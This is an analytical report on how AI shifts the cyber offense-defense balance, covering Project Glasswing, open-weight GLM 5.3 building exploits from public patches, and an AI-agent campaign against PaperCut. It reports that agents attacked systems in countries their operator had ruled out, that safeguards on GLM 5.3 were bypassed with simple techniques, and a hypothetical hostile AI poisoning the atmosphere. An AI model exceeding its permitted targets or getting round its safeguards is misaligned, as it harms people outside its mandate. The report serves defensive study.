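Overlap can also hurt defenders, because if several friendly researchers find the same flaw in one week, an attacker may find it too before the fix is ready. The Linux project has responded by requiring researchers to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), a technology news site. Attackers can also deliberately avoid the overlap, and Chauvin notes that they already concentrate on code that automated testing does not reach. Duplicate reports from researchers who want to fix the same project may therefore overstate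 how often defenders find the flaws that attackers find.

### Whether defenders make the effort and install the fixes

If the attacker finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the defender finds only 30, the attacker can use 63. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many companies are in this position because they spend little on security and rely on old software. That could be a reasonable risk when skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so these companies can no longer count on attackers to ignore them.

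*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in competitions where they had to break into opponents' systems and protect their own. When a successful defense also had to keep services running, the difference between the attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the view that attackers always have a large advantage, though it does not show that the two sides were equal. The agents also competed under shared rules and with comparable effort, so the result may not apply to a company that ignores its security updates.

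Even equal spending might not preserve a defender's lead, because attackers can target the defensive AI itself. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which attackers gain partly by degrading that AI. Each addition to the defense gives them more to degrade, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it while investing more, which is the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern.

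Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to write a fix, and users have to install it. Suppose a share u of machines have installed every available fix. On the other machines, the attacker can use every flaw it has found. The average number of usable flaws per machine is then

100p(1 − up)

At p = 0.9, the average is 9 if every machine has the fixes, but about 41 if only 60 percent do. If no more than half the machines have them, the average keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. Better search then never starts to help the defender, except on machines with the fixes. The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation, can therefore cancel the benefit of finding flaws. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security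 updates within two weeks. Some machines update automatically, so the share with current fixes may be higher.

Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities AI had discovered. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck concluded that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. Chauvin thinks attackers have left most serious flaws alone mainly because they lack time. In 2025, about 4,000 vulnerabilities received the highest severity rating, while the US government added only about 240 to its list of those that attackers were known to be using. If AI can write the exploits, attackers' lack of time will protect fewer people.

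### The argument from history

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will cause a large shift, because earlier technologies did not cause one. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, but cyberattacks remain a nuisance that economies can bear. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The yearly share of the world's population killed in war varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend.

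Tabarrok tentatively suggested that attack and defense grow together because everyone needs both. An invading state has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore leave the balance of power between two sides largely unchanged. This explanation fits rival states better than it fits a criminal and a hospital, since better security on the criminal's computer does nothing to protect the hospital.

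Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Strong defenses can prolong a war and raise the death toll, as in the First World War. Changes in territory would be a better guide. Over the very long run, the largest states have come to control much more land, and Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land.

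O'Keefe also argued that a brief advantage can have permanent results. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later becomes vulnerable. An AI system hostile to humanity might not need protection from its own weapons. If it poisoned the atmosphere, for example, only people would need sealed shelters. Tabarrok's reason for expecting attack and defense to grow together would not apply in that case.

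O'Keefe's evidence from death rates is weaker. He pointed out that conflicts killing more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide were unknown before 1600 but occurred several times a century afterward. A commenter suggested that wars had merely become more global. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed 4.5 percent of the United Kingdom's population, but it was too local to affect the worldwide rate much. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point.

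Tabarrok argues in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024) that defenders adapt to new weapons. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to kill a president, but the US Secret Service responded with armored cars and protective glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier. The value at risk is therefore the most a new weapon can cost the defender, and the actual cost is often much lower.

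This is a good objection to forecasts in which attackers improve and defenders do nothing. But the argument would still hold if the protective system cost $9 billion, and the navy would then be far worse off than before the drones existed. The argument also assumes that somebody can build the protection before an attack, and that whoever stands to lose the most decides whether to buy it.

Rare, irrecoverable events are a more serious problem for any argument from past stability. If the yearly risk of such an event had been 0.5 percent since 1400, five times the 0.1 percent limit used in the earlier examples, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of none by 2013. For a technology that has been widely available for only ten years, the chance of no such event would be about the same even with a yearly risk as high as 26 percent. Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so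 its absence from the historical record is especially weak evidence that the risk is low.

### What decides a particular case

Defenders gain most from better AI when they can fix weaknesses permanently. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) reasons that defenders who can fix each weakness they find will eventually run out of weaknesses to fix. When they can only monitor weaknesses, a longer list helps the attacker, because defenders have limited attention. He guesses that AI will favor defense in the search for software flaws and offense in spear phishing, the use of personalized messages to deceive people. Defenders can't exhaust the supply of deceptive messages, because an attacker can write a new one for every target.

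Even where full protection is possible, somebody must be willing to pay for it. Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, after which an attacker decides how hard to search. The defender often does best by spending too little to deter the attacker, because deterrence can cost more than the losses it prevents. Murphy and Stone point out that companies are rarely liable for the harm a breach does to their customers, which makes them less willing to pay for protection. Widely used software has an advantage because one company can pay to find a flaw once and supply the fix to everybody, but many organizations also run their own programs that no outside supplier will repair.

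Speed matters separately from the ability to find flaws. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker gives up when

mμ ≥ vr / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it repairs break-ins, v is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside, r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c is the cost of each unit of effort. If AI makes both sides ten times better at finding flaws, m and r both rise tenfold and the condition does not change. If the defender also learns to repair break-ins four times as fast, an attacker who had a 50 percent chance of getting in no longer has any reason to try.

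Defenders were struggling to work that fast in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix bugs that Mythos had found. Outages then hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others, which suggested that hurried fixes were breaking working systems. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected defenders early access to Mythos, had shown that AI could search large amounts of software quickly. Chauvin expected this to favor defense eventually, but only after a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, because many industrial and household devices rarely receive updates and some older ones cannot receive them at all.

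## What happened when software defenders got strong AI first?

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, gave selected software defenders a head start, meaning they had a capability before attackers or the public did. Twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, could use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave access to more than 40 unnamed organizations, and added about 150 more on June 2.

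Over the next six months, the large firms disclosed many more flaws than before and fixed reported flaws as quickly as they had before. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software fixed only a small share of the flaws the model found in their code. Attacks on the large firms' products did not clearly rise or fall.

### How far ahead the defenders were

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was 2 or 3 months ahead.

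The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Severe vulnerabilities at 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on searching for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos then found a single low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in searching was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves people time.

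Bruce Schneier was more dismissive, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did. The curl result supports him, though curl is close to a worst case for any new scanner. But the exploit-writing tests clearly contradict the view that Mythos was mostly publicity. Glasswing therefore kept a large advance in attack skill away from attackers, while part of its help to defenders was money to search for vulnerabilities.

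### The first results

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

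The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws in open-source software, of which maintainers had patched 75, and had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. A severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Few had been patched partly because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was also adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem."

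### What changed at the large firms

These early figures came from Anthropic and its partners. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used public records instead. His main source was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, an international catalog that lists each disclosed flaw with an identifier, the date and the affected vendor. He collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

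Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar companies that Chinese entities control, so none of the 267 could join. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's disclosures grew from the six months before the launch to the six months after. Anything that raised disclosures by the same proportion in both groups cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of access, provided disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

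Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws a month per firm, compared with an average of 29 before the launch. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The median time between reserving a catalog number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms do not seem to have been releasing a backlog of old reports. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about four a month per firm to 32. When Mosk analyzed the data as if the program had started a year earlier, he found no effect.

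The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are much smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government and restricts what they may share abroad. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened disclosure after April and found none. He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, and found an increase of only about 40 percent. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The shorter period probably explains part of the difference, since the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

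Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model that Anthropic made generally available in February, may explain some of the increase in disclosures. When Mosk allowed for a separate change that month, the increase he could attribute to Mythos fell to about 63 percent, with another 57 percent dating from February. The split is uncertain because some partners were already using Mythos in March. It matters for judging the defenders' head start because anyone outside the barred countries could use Opus 4.6, including some attackers. A reasonable estimate is that early access raised disclosures by 40 to 120 percent.

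The firms' repair work kept pace with these disclosures. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from outside researchers and passes them to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing flaws relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But these records cover only flaws that vendors had already fixed. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while the wider group of partners had found more than 10,000 severe ones by May. Mosk notes that a shortage of repair capacity may therefore affect flaws that are not yet in any public record.

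### What happened to attacks

More disclosures could help attackers, who can study each announcement and attack users who have not installed the fix. Mosk checked for this using two catalogs of flaws known to have been exploited, one kept by the US government and one by VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws by one month after disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms' share, mainly because fewer of the flaws were already being exploited when the firms disclosed them.

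Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk's counts for each firm add up to roughly 340 disclosures a month before the launch and 675 a month in April and May. If 6.5 are exploited in either case, the share drops from 1.9 percent to just under 1 percent. The share thus fell mostly because the firms disclosed more flaws, and the drop on its own is not evidence that anyone became safer.

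Attackers do not seem to have been using the additional flaws. A forecasting system that security teams use to rank flaws rated the new ones as no less likely to be exploited than earlier ones, although its early scores depend heavily on a flaw's type. The number of demonstration exploits also grew roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers apparently had more flaws and demonstration exploits than they could use, which fits Chauvin's view that lack of time limits them.

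Fixing unused flaws can still prevent later attacks. But the number of zero-days, here meaning flaws that attackers exploited before the vendor disclosed them, did not fall, which suggests that the fixes had not yet had this effect. A benefit might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months before Glasswing began. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, too few for six months of data to show even a fairly large change. For flaws exploited within three months, Mosk's estimate is compatible with a change ranging from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40 percent.

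His design has other limits. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which are among the most capable software companies in the world, so the results may not carry over to a hospital or a small supplier. Public records show when a vendor released a fix but not who installed it. The attackers in the study had no access to Mythos, and the result could change if they had a rival model, including an open-weight one.

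### Why so few open-source flaws were fixed

By contrast, Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models found in open-source code lists few fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, counted 37,966 findings as of November 2, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Garrity called the result "a staggering failure."

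The two numbers come from opposite ends of a long process. Anthropic (2026) publishes the stages on a dashboard, which showed these totals for November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

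The stages are not strictly sequential, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. About 87 percent of the candidates had never reached a maintainer, so maintainers can hardly be blamed for leaving them unfixed. Much of the delay was at Anthropic. The company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes it as short of people to validate findings.

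The dashboard's 629 patches cover about 12 percent of the flaws reported to maintainers, and the rest still had no known patch. In May the share patched was 6 percent, or 97 of 1,596, according to figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list.

The dashboard shows 629 patches, but the ledger beneath it lists only 217 fixes. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before revealing which project a finding concerns, which may explain some of the difference but cannot explain all of it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Most of those 421 should have appeared in the ledger 45 days later. Garrity also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's researchers through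 other public records, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. So 217 is a poor estimate of how many flaws maintainers had repaired, though the true number is still small compared with the number found.

Some of Garrity's other criticisms are stronger than his headline. In September he found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. Anthropic's 94.2 percent figure for confirmed findings also includes flaws already known and flaws that a maintainer may see no reason to fix. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, but each of these still took a maintainer's time.

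Garrity's argument about duplicates was weaker. He took the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates therefore suggest careless bookkeeping, and maintainers receiving some reports twice, more than other people finding the flaws first. Garrity did find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

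Schneier wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data", because almost nothing had been patched and Anthropic would not release details. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is normal, since publishing them would help attackers. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic posts a short code computed from the full report, so that people can later confirm that nobody altered the text. Until the report is published, outsiders can't tell from the code whether the flaw is real or serious. Mosk's study addresses part of Schneier's complaint because it does not depend on Anthropic's own counts, but nobody outside the program can yet check the 10,000 severe flaws that the partners reported.

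### Why large firms did better than volunteers

Mosk's results and VulnCheck's count can both be right because they cover mostly different software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's ledger does not include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Those firms can assign a flaw to a paid engineer who knows the program, test the repair and ship it in the next scheduled update. An open-source project may have only one volunteer maintainer, who must first work out whether a stranger's report is correct.

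Figures from May show that companies using Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. Within Mosk's group, Google's monthly disclosures rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September. Those of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, barely changed, going from about nine to between nine and ten.

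Mosk's data also omits most flaws still awaiting repair, because a flaw usually enters the data when the vendor publishes it, often with a fix. VulnCheck instead starts from every candidate, including those nobody has checked. If the partners published a ledger like Anthropic's, their record would probably look worse than it does in the CVE list, though it would be surprising if it looked as bad as the open-source one.

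### How much the head start lowered the breach probability

Glasswing has not yet produced a measurable fall in successful attacks, so any estimate of its effect on the breach probability must rely on how many usable flaws it removed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a sense of scale. Suppose attackers find 30 of every 100 flaws, and a head start doubles the share that defenders find from 30 to 60 percent. If everyone installs the fixes, the attackers' usable flaws fall from 21 to 12. If only 60 percent of machines have the fixes, the average per machine falls from about 25 to 19. If the breach probability fell in that same proportion, a world that could tolerate 1,000 uncontrolled systems could tolerate about 1,280. The real change could be smaller, because an attacker often needs only one usable flaw.

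The benefit goes first to people who use the large firms' products and install updates promptly. Some of it may spread further. According to Mosk, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Part of that shift may have begun before April. Customers of the barred firms gained much less. They include households in many countries with Chinese-made routers, which attackers often infect and add to networks of compromised devices.

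Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders without giving them the model. In August it began giving business customers the results of code scans by Mythos 5, a stronger successor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October it offered free scans to open-source projects that ask for them. Both steps spread the ability to find flaws, but most open-source projects no longer lacked that ability.

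Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month. At that rate, patching the roughly 4,500 that remained would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of those flaws may not need a fix, and maintainers may get faster with AI's help. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was only about seven months ahead of the trend, which is far too short a head start for volunteers working at this pace.

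## What happens when attackers can run capable open models?

In August 2026, four months after Project Glasswing began, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete software exploits without human help. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Using simple techniques, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's AI testing center also judged GLM 5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

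In the months that followed, attackers used open models to break into more organizations, and faster, mostly through weaknesses that already had fixes. Most of the known damage has been repairable.

### The patch gap

A software fix helps attackers as well as users, because the change shows where the old version is weak. For open-source software, the patch gap begins when the fix appears in public code, before users can install it. Mozilla, for example, adds security fixes to Firefox's public code and delivers them in a later release. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report, notes that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, which does not hide them from people who can recognize a security fix.

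In the earlier formula for usable flaws, u, the share of machines with the fix, is zero until the fix ships. Until then, defenders have found the flaw but nobody is safer, and attackers have a new clue.

The risk that a patch would reveal the flaw it fixes was tolerable while few people could turn that clue into an exploit. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes scarce expertise as the main thing that used to slow attackers at this stage. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, so keeping code secret does not remove the risk.

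Attackers sometimes do not need the fix to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of it. Open-source projects usually tell a small group about a serious flaw and ask them to keep quiet until the fix is ready. That practice is much less safe if an attacker can find the flaw from one careless remark.

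### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the patch gap by itself. They designed the test to imitate an unskilled hacker with limited resources. For each of the six Firefox releases that were current between September 17 and October 26, they gave GLM 5.3 the release, some basic tools and the information that was public on the day of the release. They first told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then let it work without help for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

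GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies that hosted the model for the researchers, including Z.ai itself, stopped them.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, or at least $17,000 per working exploit. An attacker would pay for most of the preparation only once, so the average would fall to about $3,000 after 50 releases.

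The six successes are also less independent than they look, because every attack on the most recent versions needed the same second flaw, which nobody had published. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, and the fix should make similar attacks harder. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on computing to attack Google Chrome without success, but they did not think this showed that Chrome was safe from stronger open models or better instructions. They made no claim about the overall balance between attack and defense.

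The second flaw bears on whether stronger models find everything that weaker ones find, a question Withers (2025) raised a year earlier in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS. If they do, defenders with the newest model can remove every flaw that an attacker's older open model could discover. But Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Mythos, and GLM 5.3 still found something useful. Unless the flaw was in code added after that search, this shows that defenders who search first with a better model can still miss flaws that a weaker one finds.

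Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a fix that becomes public just after one release may wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs between 12 hours and two days to build an exploit then has at least five days to use it. Faster releases would shorten that time. Mozilla could also keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, although that makes it harder for volunteers to review them.

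Attackers had begun to automate the same work by November. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found a program on an attacker's server that monitored popular web applications for security updates, wrote exploits for the flaws those updates fixed, and launched the attacks with no human involved.

### The PaperCut campaign

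The best-documented attack with an open model began on August 31, 2026, and took three days. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a network of internet sensors, traced it to a single operator who probably spoke Russian. The operator directed hundreds of AI agents running on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. The target was PaperCut, printing software used by schools and offices. Its maker had published a security advisory four days before the attack began.

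The first break-in at a real organization came just under four hours after the operator started work, and full control of that organization's network took about two more hours. When the main campaign began the next morning, the agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, they had compromised 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries. The systems belonged to 395 organizations that GreyNoise identified and some that it could not. Nearly half of the systems were at schools, universities and other educational organizations.

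| Outcome | PaperCut systems |
|---|---|
| Compromised | 440 |
| Credentials taken | 280 |
| Deeper system or network secrets taken | 147 |
| Full control of the network | 12 |

GreyNoise concluded from the last number that ordinary security measures still work. In at least one case, a commercial firewall stopped the attack completely. But the operator did not follow up on every break-in right away, so some of the other networks may have survived only because nobody had tried to take them over yet. When the agents did gain full control, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes.

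The campaign also shows how one attacker can create work for hundreds of defenders. If each identified organization needed just two days of one employee's time to clean up, that would total 790 working days, compared with the operator's three. GreyNoise could not tell whether the operator meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access, though earlier break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion.

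The operator had given the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but by GreyNoise's counts, 20 of the compromised systems were in those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. The harm was minor, but the agents did attack targets their operator had ruled out, and an attempt rate based only on human intentions would not include such attacks.

Attackers reached this level of automation with closed models. In June, the security newsletter Risky Business described a hacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and let them work out the rest. No company can cut off a hacker who runs an open model on a private machine, and the newsletter judged that the same person could by then do as well that way.

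### October 2026

A run of critical disclosures that some people called "Black October" came seven weeks after the PaperCut campaign. It included flaws in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code, and in PHP, a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use. Word of the PHP flaws leaked before the fix was ready. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the public disclosure. Working attacks followed within three days. Amazon's security chief wrote that AI makes it cheaper to turn a fix or an advisory into an exploit. Attackers exploited leaked flaws long before AI, though, so the PHP case is weaker evidence about open models than the PaperCut campaign is.

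These events led Nathan Lambert, a prominent writer on open models, to reexamine a view he had published a few weeks earlier. He had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM 5.3 had reached the capability that people feared in Mythos, and after more than a month there was little public sign that much had changed. He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but not a sudden jump in risk.

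Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly stands by this but admits to being nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how everybody builds and maintains software. He also gives more credit to people who predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster. He distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder, which he had seen plenty of by the end of October, and public infrastructure failing, which he had not seen.

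His original argument relied on too short a period. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, and the worst disclosures came soon after he wrote. His revised position is more convincing, but part of his evidence is a report that cyber emergency teams were under strain. He takes the strain as a sign that the system was working, though it could equally mean that the teams had little capacity left for a larger attack.

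### Why defense lags

*One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), offers an explanation. Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins it with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works. AI agents are good at tasks like this because they can try something, see that it failed and try again.

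Defenders, unlike attackers, often can't tell whether they have succeeded, since a network that nobody has broken into may be well protected or just lucky. They also have to work on live systems, where a bad update can cause the outage they are trying to prevent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that a human therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of the obstacles the agency had in mind, such as getting money to replace an old server, or approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break.

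Withers points out that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI better than defenders can. An attacker whose tool fails 98 percent of the time can still break into 200 of 10,000 targets. A hospital whose tool installs 50 urgent updates a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong has one outage a year on average. The hospital may switch its tool off, even though it is far more reliable than the attacker's. Companies can reduce this problem by automating the actions that are easiest to reverse, and Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summarizing reports about new threats.

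Withers also worries about cost. The best AI results increasingly depend on running a model for a long time, and defenders have far more to check. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per program, a company with 2,000 programs must pay $2 million to search them all, while an attacker can pick one and pay $1,000. The cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year, which helps defenders over time. But attackers can buy newer capability too, and the company must search again whenever its software changes.

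AI can watch a whole network around the clock and defenders can share what they learn, so Withers did not conclude that attackers would win. He gave more space to the dangers because a shift toward attack would be so serious, not because he thought the evidence for it was stronger. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM 5.3's predecessor to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

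Organizations that update slowly are in the worst position. Murphy and Stone cite research that put the average time to turn a flaw into an exploit, before AI could help, at about three weeks. The table shows how many days an organization is exposed if attackers instead need one day after the fix is released.

| Organization installs the fix after | Exposed if an exploit takes 21 days | Exposed if an exploit takes 1 day |
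|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 days | 0 days |
| 14 days | 0 days | 13 days |
| 90 days | 69 days | 89 days |

The organization that is slowest to update gains the most days of exposure and ends up with the most in total. But the situation changes more for an organization that updates every two weeks, because its policy used to protect it and no longer does. PaperCut's users had four days between the advisory and the attack. Only about a third of British businesses had a policy of updating at least every two weeks.

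Cheaper attacks also put small firms at risk. If breaking into a firm has a 1 percent chance of yielding $100,000, the expected gain is $1,000, and no criminal would spend $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time on it. If a model can do the same work for $50 of computing, the firm is worth attacking. Many firms would be easy targets. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone use, 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack succeeds, which suggests that defenses will improve too late to prevent many of the first attacks.

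Security researcher Florian Roth thinks faster detection will not be enough. He points out in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. The agents' fastest takeover in the PaperCut campaign would have been over long before then. Roth recommends that organizations instead remove from the internet everything that people do not need for their work, which leaves attackers less to search.

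### Did attacks rise?

The evidence against a large shift toward attackers was fairly good in September. Software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, and Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) also found in April that Britain's rate of nationally significant incidents had been roughly steady since October 2025. In July, according to SecurityWeek, the NCSC had still not seen an attack on real systems that was fully autonomous from first break-in to final goal.

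By December, this was only partly true. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes a series of incidents since September in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made programs that direct AI agents through an attack. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that some services went down and attackers got into other systems. None of the weaknesses was new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agency attributed this to the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. On November 30, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to numerous incidents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations.

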